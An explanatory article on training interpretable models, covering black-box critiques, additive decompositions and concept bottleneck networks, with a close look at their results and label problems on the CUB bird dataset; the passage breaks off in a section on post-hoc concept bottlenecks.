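# Training neural networks, tree ensembles and support vector machines to be interpretable by construction

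## Opaque models and models built to be read

A supervised machine learning model is a function fitted to examples, each of which pairs an input, such as a photograph or a row of a table, with the right answer. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function until its predictions come close to those answers. The pixels of the photograph, or the columns of the table, are the model's features. Deep neural networks, ensembles of decision trees and support vector machines are widely used families of such models. They usually predict well, but a person usually cannot tell from the fitted numbers why an input got its prediction.

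Such a model is commonly called a black box. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) uses the term both for a function too complicated for anyone to comprehend and for a function that its owner keeps secret. Publishing a secret function solves the problem of secrecy, but not that of complexity. One possible remedy for complexity is to restrict what training may produce, so that the finished model has a structure a person can read. Such a model is called inherently interpretable, because people are meant to read the same structure that computes the prediction.

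### How the three families predict

A deep neural network passes the input through a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the layer below by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. The numbers in the last layer before the output form the input's embedding, and the output layer computes a score for each class from weighted sums of them. Training adjusts all the weights, often many millions of them, to reduce the prediction error. Nothing in this procedure ties a unit to a property that a person could name. In *Ante-Hoc Methods for Interpretable Deep Models*, Di Marino, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2025) attribute the opacity to the layers extracting their own features and representing the input in a space that people cannot comprehend. A bird classifier may well rely on wing colour, but that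 information can be spread across hundreds of units, and a single unit can respond to several unrelated properties. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) traces the problem to the training objective, which rewards prediction and so creates no readable variables that the prediction must depend on.

A decision tree sorts an input by yes-or-no questions about single features (is the patient over 60?) until it reaches a leaf, which holds a prediction. A short tree is easy to follow, but an ensemble combines many trees. In a random forest, which Breiman (2001) presented in *Random Forests*, each tree grows from a random resample of the training rows and chooses each question from a random subset of the features. The trees then vote, or the forest averages their outputs. The randomness helps by making the trees less correlated, since a forest's error depends on both the accuracy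 of its trees and the correlation between them. Gradient boosting, which Friedman (2001) developed in *Greedy function approximation*, builds a sum of trees in sequence, fitting each new tree, usually a small one, to the errors left by the earlier trees.

An ensemble of 500 trees, each six questions deep, has up to 32,000 leaves, and a single prediction combines 500 of them after 3,000 comparisons. The same feature appears in hundreds of trees, at different thresholds and after different earlier questions, so no single part of the ensemble shows the effect of age or blood pressure. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) graded his own inventions for interpretability, giving single trees an A+ and forests an F.

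A support vector machine in its basic form separates two classes with a flat boundary. It computes a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and the sign of the result decides the class. Many boundaries may separate the same training points, so training picks the one with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest points, and penalizes points that end up too close or on the wrong side. A person can read the weights when there are five features, but with 20,000 gene measurements nearly every gene gets some weight, and the prediction is a sum of thousands of small contributions. Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a supposedly readable type of model with enough dimensions can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

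For curved boundaries the machine replaces the weighted sum of features with a weighted sum of similarities:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, K(x_i, x)$$

In this formula, $x_i$ is a training point, $y_i$ is its class (+1 or −1), and the kernel $K$ measures how similar two inputs are. The weight $\alpha_i$ is zero except for the support vectors, which are the training points on the edge of the margin, inside it, or on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Individual features no longer have their own weights. To explain one prediction, a reader would have to check the input's similarity to every support vector, and there may be thousands.

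### Explaining the model afterwards

The usual way to explain an opaque model is to leave it unchanged and apply a second method, which produces a post-hoc explanation. A saliency map, for example, marks the pixels to which a class score was most sensitive. A surrogate is a simple model fitted to the complicated model's predictions. A probe is a small classifier that tests whether a property can be recovered from a network's embedding. According to Lipton, inherent transparency addresses how a model works, while post-hoc methods address what else we can learn from it.

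*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) lists specific ways such methods can fail. Attribution methods depend on surrogates that hold only near one input. Probes show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express an embedding as a combination of a few features that are easier to interpret, reproduce the original embedding only approximately. Researchers can change an internal component and measure the effect on the output, which the survey considers a partial remedy.

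Rudin's objection applies to any method of explaining an opaque model. If an explanation matched everything the original model computes, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. So if the original is still necessary, the explanation must differ from it somewhere, and the user does not know where. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%, and a judge or doctor deciding a single case cannot tell which group it belongs to.

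Agreement on the predictions would not be enough either, because two models can produce the same outputs from different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. But race correlates with both in the data, so an approximation can put weight on race even if COMPAS uses only age and criminal history. The COMPAS formula is secret, so it is hard to establish from outside whether the score depends on race, and Rudin claims only that ProPublica's approximation could not settle the question.

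The argument is strong against an approximation offered as a full account of a model, but weaker against partial accounts that are exact. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, point to the curve that shows how one person's prediction changes as a single feature varies and the others stay fixed. A program draws that curve by querying the model itself, so the curve is exact for that person, but it may not hold for another person. The same function can also be written in an unreadable form and a readable one, and an exact rewriting of the first into the second is an explanation that equals the model. Rudin allows for this case and would then count the original as interpretable.

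Some networks fall between the two approaches. Di Marino and colleagues call interpretability strong when the readable component helps to compute the output, and weak when it contributes only indirectly, for instance through the training loss. A weakly interpretable network can display a list of properties next to a prediction that it computed without using them.

### Why a readable structure may still go unread

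Sokol and Vogt accept that transparency is necessary but deny that it is sufficient. A decision tree with thousands of leaves is fully open to inspection but still hard to understand. A linear model with only a few weights doesn't help if its inputs are coordinates of a neural embedding, because the reader does not know what the coordinates mean. Even a small tree can mislead. Sokol and Vogt cite a study by Bell and colleagues in which people who were asked for the most important feature in a drawing of a tree tended to pick the one at the top, which may not be the most important. Smaller models are also not always clearer. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reviews an experiment in which users found the larger models more comprehensible on one of two datasets.

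Lipton also warns that a reader can see a linear model's true weights and still draw a false conclusion from them. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy and weak immunity as features.

This objection conflicts with Rudin's position less than it seems to. Rudin defines an interpretable model as one constrained in form so that it is useful to someone or obeys known structure in the domain, and says that no all-purpose definition can exist. The objection is to inferring that people understand a model because it is additive or has a concept layer. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, set out three requirements for that understanding. The model and the user must mean the same thing by each concept. The concepts alone must determine the output.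 And the user must be able to work through how the model combines the concepts, which rules out, for example, a rule with a thousand conditions. A design can fail any one of these requirements while meeting the other two.

Designers also choose how much a person should be able to do with the model. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if each part makes sense on its own. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies these standards to common model types and finds that models built from separate feature curves and interaction terms can be computationally complex and still decomposable. For example, a doctor can't compute thirty curves mentally but can look at the curve for age and object to it.

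### Three constraints on training

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the general recipe as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Loss}(f, z_i) + C\cdot\text{Penalty}(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{Constraint}(f)$$

The loss measures prediction error on each of the $n$ training examples $z_i$. The penalty, weighted by the constant $C$, counts against models that are hard to read, and the constraint rules out some models altogether. The designer's task is to choose the penalty and the constraint, though according to the paper a solution may still not be interpretable enough to use. Three choices matter most for the model families above.

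A network can make predictions from named concepts. In a network that identifies birds from photographs, for example, one part scores properties such as "striped chest" or "hooked beak", and another part computes the species from those scores alone. A person can then check the scores against the photograph.

For a tree ensemble, the designer can limit the interaction order, the number of features that may act jointly in any one part of the prediction. Even if the ensemble contains thousands of trees, their sum then reduces to a set of curves and two-way charts.

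The remaining constraint limits the number of features a model uses. It suits support vector machines because they otherwise give weight to every feature. Training must then set most weights to exactly zero.

A sparse model has few nonzero parts, but the term is ambiguous unless one specifies which parts. An ordinary support vector machine may be sparse in support vectors, because most training points get a weight of zero, and still use all 20,000 features. A network can have few nonzero weights but no unit whose role anyone can name. For tabular data, Rudin argues for models with few parts, reasoning that people can handle only about seven things at once.

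### Writing a model as a sum of effects

Interaction order has an exact meaning, which comes from the functional ANOVA decomposition (the name is short for analysis of variance). *SAILS* (2026) states it for any square-integrable function, a mild condition that practical models meet:

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k) + \dots + f_{1,2,\dots,p}(x_1, \dots, x_p)$$

The constant $f_0$ is the intercept. Each $f_j$ is a main effect and depends on only one feature. Each $f_{jk}$ is a second-order interaction, the joint contribution of two features beyond their main effects. Later terms involve three features, then four, up to all $p$. The terms are unique only under extra conditions. For example, *A Compositional Kernel Model for Feature Learning* (2025) assumes that the features are independent and the terms are orthogonal.

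An invented model of a city's bicycle rentals per hour shows how to read such a sum. Its features are the temperature, the hour, and whether the day is a working day. The intercept is 120 rentals, the average over all hours. The main effect of temperature rises to +35 at 22 degrees and falls to −15 at 36 degrees. The main effect of the hour is +50 at eight in the morning. A working day adds 4 and a day off subtracts 10. The only interaction is between the hour and the type of day. At eight in the morning, it adds 40 on a working day and subtracts 100 on a day off.

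Read aloud, the prediction for eight o'clock on a working day at 22 degrees goes like this: "Start from 120. The weather is pleasant, so add 35. It is eight in the morning, so add 50. It is a working day, so add 4, and people are commuting at this hour, so add another 40. That makes 249." On a day off the same hour and weather give 120 + 35 + 50 − 10 − 100, or 95. (The commuters are the reader's own guess. The model contains only the number.)

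Temperature does not interact with any other variable, so a reader can state its effect on its own. Going from 22 to 36 degrees reduces rentals by 50 at any hour of any day. The effect of the hour, however, depends on the type of day.

With ten features, the full decomposition has 1,024 terms, including 10 main effects, 45 pairs and 120 triples. If the designer excludes every term involving more than two features, 55 charts and an intercept remain. Main effects appear as curves. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, report the argument for stopping at pairs, which is that a heat map can still display a pair. A triple needs a stack of heat maps. When the outcome is yes or no, the sum of the terms usually gives the logarithm of the odds, which a fixed formula converts into a probability.

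Trees can be used to build a model of this form. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) notes that a sum of trees is hard to read even though each tree is readable, and uses a separate sum of trees to approximate each term of the decomposition. The trees allow each term to take a flexible shape, and the reader interprets the terms instead of the trees.

### Which constraint suits which data

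A single pixel in an image means nothing by itself. Rudin and colleagues question whether using only a few pixels would make an image classifier interpretable, and a curve plotting the prediction against one pixel's brightness would be no better. Interpretable image models therefore need concepts, a layer of meaningful quantities between the raw input and the prediction. Models for most text need them too, because a word's contribution depends on the words around it. An older kind of text classifier only counts words, which turns the text into a very wide table.

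When a table's columns are already meaningful, the difficulty is usually in capturing the shape of the effects. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives the example of predicting reoffending from age, where risk should fall with age and then level off. A model can capture this with a main-effect curve but not with a straight line. Limiting the interaction order, which is the number of features each term can combine, suits this kind of data.

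Curves stop helping when the dataset has very many features. With 20,000 genes, there would be 20,000 main effects and almost 200 million possible pairwise interactions. The number of features has to come down first, and a linear support vector machine with a few dozen nonzero weights is a natural choice, especially when there are too few patients to estimate thousands of curves. Marcinkevičs and Vogt describe sparse additive models, which combine the two constraints by keeping the curves and dropping most of the features.

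The data also affect how much a constraint reduces accuracy. In noisy problems, such as predicting reoffending or equipment failure, the same input can lead to different outcomes. Rudin argued in 2025 that this noise leaves many different models with about the same error. If there are enough of them, and if simple models can approximate complicated ones well, then some of the near-best models are likely to be simple. Rudin's project on New York's electrical grid is consistent with this. On a fixed dataset the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and the predictions improved through reading the models and correcting the data.

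No such assurance extends to images and language, where the input almost entirely determines the label and complex networks dominate. Barbiero and colleagues hold that even there the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design, and they report interpretable language models that match opaque equivalents. Rudin and colleagues also reject a general trade-off, but grant that accuracy almost always falls as a model gets sparser, especially when it becomes extremely small. A designer who cuts a model from forty features to four should expect to lose some accuracy, and has to measure the loss on the data at hand.

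## Training a network to predict labelled concepts first

As early as 2009, researchers recognised faces and animals with models that predicted named concepts first, but networks trained directly from pixels to class were soon more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which showed how to convert any such network into one that predicts concepts first. Later work on these models largely builds on that paper.

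A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The concept encoder $g$ turns the input $x$ into $k$ scores, one per concept. The label predictor $f$ turns the scores into the final prediction:

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

The name comes from the narrow passage in the middle. Everything that $f$ receives about the image has to pass through the $k$ scores.

### From a list of concepts to a trained model

The designer starts with a list of concepts, ideally properties that experts already use for the decision and can check in a single input. To grade arthritis from knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues used signs that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. They began with 18 signs and dropped eight that were absent from at least 95% of the training data, because the encoder had too few positive examples to learn them and keeping them made the predicted grade less accurate. A long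 list is also harder to read. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) kept only six concepts for telling two sparrow species apart.

Annotators then label every training example with its concepts as well as its class. This step takes the most work. The standard benchmark, Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), has 11,788 photographs of 200 species and 312 yes-or-no attributes per photograph, which makes about 3.7 million judgements. Once the model is in use, the encoder predicts the concepts, so nobody has to label them.

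Next the designer takes an ordinary network, resizes one layer to $k$ units, and adds a loss that trains each unit to match its concept. The layers after it form the label predictor $f$. If $f$ is linear, each concept has one visible weight per class. Koh and colleagues used a linear $f$ for the birds but a small three-layer network for the knees, so a reader can check the knee model's concepts but cannot follow how the model combines them. Bogani and colleagues used simpler parts. They left a pretrained network unchanged, fitted one support vector machine per concept to its embeddings, and fitted a logistic regression to the concept labels of 51 sparrows. Their model classified 81.4% of the test birds correctly.

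### Three ways to train the two parts

Training example $i$ has input $x_i$, concept labels $c_i = (c_{i1}, \dots, c_{ik})$ and class $y_i$. The loss $L_C$ measures the error of one concept score, and $L_Y$ measures the error of the final prediction.

In independent training, the designer fits the two parts separately, and $f$ learns from the true concept labels:

$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_C\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big), \qquad \hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c_i), y_i\big)$$

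In sequential training, the designer fits $\hat{g}$ in the same way and then fits $f$ to the encoder's scores:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat{g}(x_i)), y_i\big)$$

In joint training, both parts learn at once from a weighted sum:

$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

Independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), but the label predictor learns from perfect concept labels and then has to use the encoder's imperfect scores. If the encoder often confuses red bellies with reddish-brown ones, an independently trained $f$ relies on belly colour as if the score were always right, whereas a sequentially trained $f$ can learn to give it less weight.

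Joint training lets the encoder change how it represents a concept whenever that improves the final prediction. This usually raises accuracy, but it also makes leakage more likely, where the concept scores carry information about the class beyond the named concepts, as *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found for the knee data.

In joint training, the weight $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with a narrow layer whose units need not match any concept. As it grows, joint training approaches sequential training. No single value suits every dataset. Koh and colleagues looked for the value that gave the best final predictions while keeping concept accuracy high, and chose 0.01 for the bird dataset and 1 for the knee dataset. When they tried 0.01 on the knee dataset, replacing the predicted concepts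 with the true ones made the predicted grades slightly less accurate.

### Correcting a concept by hand

An intervention replaces a predicted concept score with a value that a person supplies, and then recomputes the prediction. Take an invented model that decides whether a bird belongs to a certain sparrow species, using three concepts like those of Bogani and colleagues. For one photograph the encoder gives 0.2 for "striped chest", 0.9 for "warm-coloured eyebrow" and 0.1 for "crest". The label predictor has the weights 2, 1 and −1 and a constant of −1.5, so its logit (the logarithm of the odds) is

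$$2(0.2) + 1(0.9) - 1(0.1) - 1.5 = -0.3$$

A logit of −0.3 corresponds to a probability of 0.43, and the model rejects the species. A user looks at the photograph, sees stripes on the chest, and sets that score to 1:

$$2(1) + 1(0.9) - 1(0.1) - 1.5 = 1.3$$

The probability rises to 0.79 and the answer changes. If the user had instead corrected the crest score from 0.1 to 0, the probability would have risen only to 0.45. A correction changes the probability most when the score is far off and the concept has a large weight.

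In this example $f$ takes probabilities as input, so the user's "yes" becomes a 1. In their sequential and joint bird models, Koh and colleagues connected $f$ to the encoder's raw logits, which have no upper limit, so they replaced a "yes" with the 95th percentile of that concept's logits over the training data and a "no" with the 5th percentile. For instance, if 95% of training images have a chest logit below 3, "striped" becomes 3.

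An intervention shows how the model's output depends on a score, but not what would happen if the property itself changed. In an example from Koh and colleagues, swelling in a knee might predict arthritis well without causing it. Correcting the swelling score would then improve the prediction, even though reducing the swelling would not treat the arthritis.

### The original experiments on knees and birds

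The knee data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), which follows patients who have arthritis or are at risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients, with no patient in both the training and the test set. The model first predicted ten graded clinical signs, then used them to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3. In the bird experiment, it predicted one of CUB's 200 species from 112 yes-or-no attributes. The ordinary network had the same layers but was trained without the concept loss. To compare concept errors, Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes for the concepts to this network after training.

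| Model | Knee grade (RMSE) | Knee concepts (RMSE) | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |

RMSE, the root mean square error, is a typical distance between the predicted and true values. On the knee data, the bottleneck did not increase the error, and two of the three training schemes did slightly better than the ordinary network. On the bird data, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than 6 with the other schemes. Koh and colleagues call the models comparable overall, which seems fair for the knee data but too favourable for the bird data.

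The knees are a favourable case, because radiologists use these same signs to assign the grade. The concept labels also reduced the amount of data needed. A sequential model trained on about a quarter of the knee data matched the ordinary network trained on all of it. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from linear regression with normally distributed inputs. They compare how far an independent bottleneck model and a standard one remain above the lowest possible error as the training set grows:

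$$\frac{\text{excess error with bottleneck}}{\text{excess error without}} \le \frac{k/d + r}{1 + r}$$

Here $d$ is the number of input features, and $r$ is the variance of the noise in the concept labels divided by the variance of the noise in the final labels. With 10 concepts, 1,000 features and $r = 0.1$, the bound is 10%. If the concept labels are much noisier than the final labels, the bound approaches 100% and the guaranteed advantage shrinks towards zero.

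The bottleneck models for birds also depended less on backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto one kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, and the joint bottleneck model in 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as "black wing", so it appears against many backgrounds during training. The researchers do not expect this benefit from an arbitrary list of concepts.

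A program, rather than people, carried out the interventions by replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones. On the knee data it corrected the signs in a fixed order, starting with those that had helped most on separate validation data, and two corrections out of ten reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the bird data it corrected related attributes together, since a person who sees a red wing also knows that it isn't black. It chose these groups at random and had to correct several for a large gain.

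Independently trained models gained the most from corrections on both tasks. When the program corrected all ten knee signs, the independent model had the lowest error, although it was the least accurate of the three without corrections. Full correction removes the mismatch, because the input then resembles the data $f$ was trained on. A designer who expects experts to correct many concepts therefore has reason to train independently, while joint training suits a model that will mostly run without corrections.

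Good concept scores did not guarantee useful corrections. When Koh and colleagues replaced the knee model's three-layer $f$ with a linear one, accuracy before correction stayed about the same, but corrections helped less. They could not explain this. On the birds, they trained a joint model whose $f$ read probabilities instead of logits. It made more errors than the logit version before correction (22.4% against 19.9%), but corrections helped it more.

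The order of corrections matters too when there are 112 concepts. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) cites an earlier policy for choosing which concepts to correct, which halved the prediction error after 12 corrections on average, compared with 43 for random selection.

### Later variants

More recent comparisons show a larger accuracy gap on CUB. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) report 91.9% for a network trained only on species and 70.8% for a jointly trained bottleneck model of the original kind. The best existing variants they tested reached about 76%, and their training penalty, which limits how much image information the concepts retain, raised the highest figure to 77.8%. On AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs, the gap was much smaller, with 89.3% for the unrestricted network and 88.4% for the best existing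 variants. Results from different papers need to be compared with caution, since Koh and colleagues had reported 80.1% on CUB for the original joint model.

One line of work widens the bottleneck. In a concept embedding model, which Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Concept Embedding Models*, the network computes two vectors for each concept from the image. One, $u_i$, stands for the concept being present, and the other, $w_i$, for its being absent. A scoring function estimates the probability $p_i$ that the concept is present, and the label predictor receives the mixture

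$$v_i = p_i u_i + (1-p_i) w_i$$

If the model gives 0.1 for a concept that a user can see, the user sets $p_i$ to 1, and the "present" vector replaces the mixture. To prepare $f$ for such changes, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues inserted the true concept value at random during training, with a probability of 0.25 for each concept. With this method, which they call RandInt, their model responded more strongly to corrections and lost little accuracy when a few corrections were wrong.

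The vectors help most when the concept list is too short. In a test on photographs of celebrities, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues supplied six yes-or-no concepts for 256 classes. Six concepts have 64 combinations, so a model that passes on only yes-or-no values can predict at most 64 of the classes. The concept embedding model was about 5 points more accurate than a network trained without concepts. Some of that accuracy must come from information in the vectors that the six displayed scores do not show. With 112 concepts and 16 numbers per vector, $f$ takes 1,792 numbers as input, while the user sees 112.

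Another line of work makes each correction go further. In the original model, a user who marks a bird's main colour as yellow leaves the score for "yellow crown" unchanged, although the two usually occur together. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, have the encoder predict a joint normal distribution over all concept logits, with a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that records which logits rise and fall together. When a user corrects the concepts in a set $S$, and so moves their logits to $\eta'_S$, the means of the remaining logits shift by the standard rule for normal distributions:

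$$\bar{\mu} = \mu_{\setminus S} + \Sigma_{\setminus S,S}\,\Sigma_{S,S}^{-1}\,(\eta'_S - \mu_S)$$

Suppose the logit for yellow main colour has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the logit for yellow crown, whose mean is −0.4. If the correction raises the first logit by 2, the mean of the second rises by 1, to 0.6. The probability of a yellow crown, computed at these means, rises from 0.40 to 0.65 without the user correcting the crown. For a yellow bird with a black crown, the same update wrongly raises this probability until the user corrects the crown as well.

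The percentile rule can fail here because a user's "yes" would lower a logit that the model had already placed above the 95th percentile, shifting every related concept in the wrong direction. Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore choose the new logit within a statistical confidence region and allow it to move only towards the user's answer.

Before any correction, their model reached 69.9% on CUB, against 69.6% for a concept embedding model and 67.7% for a bottleneck that passes on only yes-or-no concept values. The main benefit appeared after the first few corrections, when its accuracy rose faster than that of the competing models. The concept embedding model responded weakly to corrections, but Vandenhirtz and colleagues had left out RandInt so that no model was trained specifically for interventions. A rival design that predicts each concept in turn from those before it did as well or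 better once a user had corrected nearly all the concepts, but its predictions took 15 times as long. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) extends the approach by adding variables outside the concept list, which also shift when a user corrects a related concept.

### When the concept labels are at fault

All these models learn what a concept means from its labels. Concept accuracy measures only the listed concepts, so a missing concept does not lower it. The omission instead causes errors that remain after a user has corrected every listed concept. A designer can check for missing concepts before training the encoder by fitting $f$ on the true concept labels and measuring its accuracy on new examples.

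Adding vectors does not reliably make up for missing concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tests models on artificial robots, where the researchers know exactly which concept is missing. A concept embedding model encoded the missing property, the shape of the robot's feet, but made little use of it for foot types it had not seen in training. In another variant, ProbCBM, a user's correction swaps in a learned vector for "present" or "absent". When the encoder cannot recognise a concept, these two vectors are nearly identical, so the correction has almost no effect.

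Annotators also make mistakes. Each photograph in CUB had one annotator, a crowdworker who was not a bird expert, and what one worker called a red belly another called reddish-brown. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, Mun and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of errors by randomly flipping a share of CUB's concept labels before training. With 40% of the labels flipped, concept accuracy fell from 96.5% to 85.4% and species accuracy from 74.3% to 4.0%.

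A concept accuracy of 85.4% is low when the concepts are rare. Koh and colleagues put the average ratio of present to absent labels at about one to nine, so an encoder that always predicted "absent" would be right about 90% of the time. The average also hides differences between concepts. Park and colleagues found that about 23% of the concepts accounted for most of the loss, and for 189 of the 200 species these included the five concepts with the most influence on the prediction. A designer should therefore measure, for each concept, how often the encoder detects it when it is present.

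Correcting the predicted concepts did not fully offset the effect of noisy training labels. When Park and colleagues replaced every predicted concept with its true value, the model trained on clean labels reached 99.8% accuracy, compared with 95.7% when 20% of the training labels were flipped and 53.1% when 40% were flipped. The label predictor had learned wrong weights from the noisy labels, so it made errors even when given correct concepts. The flips were random, whereas real annotators tend to confuse similar colours in similar ways, so the figures show how the failure works better than they predict its size in another dataset.

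Koh and colleagues tried to remove such noise from CUB by taking a majority vote within each species, which created the dataset's most consequential fault. If more than half of the photographs of a species have the label "striped chest", every photograph of that species gets it, including one taken from behind. The vote also erases differences between males and females. Most later studies adopted these labels. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) defends the vote because the original labels are so noisy, but warns that it can harm fairness.

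*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared the species-level labels with the annotators' labels for each photograph. The two agreed on about 82% of the image-concept pairs. Agreement rose to just 84% or so when only labels marked as certain by the annotators were included, so doubtful annotations explain little of the mismatch.

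High accuracy on the species-level labels is therefore evidence that an encoder infers some concepts from the species instead of detecting them in the image. An encoder that reported exactly what the annotators saw would be about 82% accurate on these labels, but published models reach 95% or more. To reach that accuracy, an encoder has to give a bird seen from behind a high score for a striped chest, which it can do only by recognising the species from other cues and then predicting the concepts typical of that species.

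The species-level labels also make the concept list look more complete than it is. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues treat the 112 attributes as a full description of the task, which is true after the vote because each species then has its own pattern of yes and no. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the labels for individual photographs, the best one identified only 37.5% of the species. They do not regard this as a strict limit, since those labels are noisy and a photograph can contain finer evidence than a yes or no. It is still far below the 70% or more that bottleneck models commonly reach on CUB.

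Interventions also work less well. If the "striped chest" score tracks the species, $f$ learns to use it as evidence about the whole bird, so a user who corrects the score after looking at the chest supplies a number with a different meaning. Simulated corrections hide this problem because the program fills in the species' typical value, which reveals part of the answer. The 99.8% ceiling that Park and colleagues found with clean labels reflects this, and a person working from the photograph should not be expected to reach it.

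Koh and colleagues acknowledge that their bird results are optimistic, and they tried not to correct scores for body parts that were not visible. According to their main text, they left these scores unchanged, but according to their appendix, they set them to 0, which means "no stripes" for a striped bird seen from behind. CUB records which parts are visible in each photograph, but they did not use this information in training, so their encoder still learned to predict stripes on chests hidden from the camera.

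## Getting concepts without labelling them by hand

Few applications have a dataset like CUB, in which people labelled every photograph with its concepts. One common way to avoid that work is to have a language model write a list of concepts and a second model score every image against it. Another is to have an algorithm find recurring patterns in a network's embeddings, which are named afterwards. Both methods usually keep a pretrained network unchanged and train only small layers on top of it. Without human labels, though, the designer can't directly measure whether a score tracks the property it is named after.

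### Scoring images against a written list

The scoring usually relies on CLIP, a vision-language model that turns images and phrases into embeddings of the same length. Its training moved the embeddings of an image and its caption towards the same direction. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two embeddings $a$ and $b$ agree:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and a photograph had the embedding (3, 4). A phrase at (4, 3), say "striped chest", would score (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, and a phrase at (4, −3), say "crest", would score 0. Embeddings in common versions of CLIP have 512 numbers.

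The post-hoc concept bottleneck model of 2023 adds a concept layer and a small label predictor to a trained network. It is called post-hoc because these parts are added after the network is trained, but the finished model predicts from its concept scores, so it is not a post-hoc explanation. The concept layer learns from either a separate dataset with concept labels or CLIP's embeddings of phrases.

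The label-free concept bottleneck model, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in the same year, needs no labelled concepts at all. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, reran its procedure for comparison with their own:

1. A language model lists concepts for each class in answer to three prompt templates.
2. Filters remove phrases that are too long, too similar to a class name or to another phrase, or weakly matched to the training images according to CLIP.
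3. CLIP scores every training image against every remaining phrase, and a linear layer on the network's embedding learns to reproduce those scores. A last filter drops the concepts that this layer failed to learn.
4. A sparse linear label predictor learns the classes from the scores, with about 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

Filtering out class names prevents circular explanations, such as recognising a sparrow by its "sparrow-like appearance". LaBo, another 2023 design, also combines phrases from a language model with scores from CLIP.

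The written list is quick to make, but its phrases may not match anything the network encodes. CLIP's scores can also be wrong, and the accuracy of the final prediction may not reveal it. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the learned concept directions with random ones and still got competitive accuracy. Their explanation is easiest to follow in the linear case. Suppose every embedding $a$ lies in a space of only $m$ dimensions, with the columns of $U$ as its axes. A random matrix $P$ with at least $m$ rows turns $a$ into meaningless "concept" scores $c = Pa$, and the label predictor can undo this step:

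$$a = U(PU)^{\dagger} c$$

The dagger marks the pseudoinverse, a generalised matrix inverse. The predictor can recover the embedding and then apply the original network's output layer. This makes the bottleneck equivalent to an ordinary linear classifier, whatever the scores are called.

Schmalwasser and colleagues trace wrong scores to two causes. If the concept layer learned from a separate dataset, the same property may look different there. "Striped" learned from fabrics may not transfer to feathers. Drawing on the theory of domain adaptation, they bound the error on the designer's own images:

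$$\text{error on task} \le \text{error on concept data} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{divergence} + \text{remaining terms}$$

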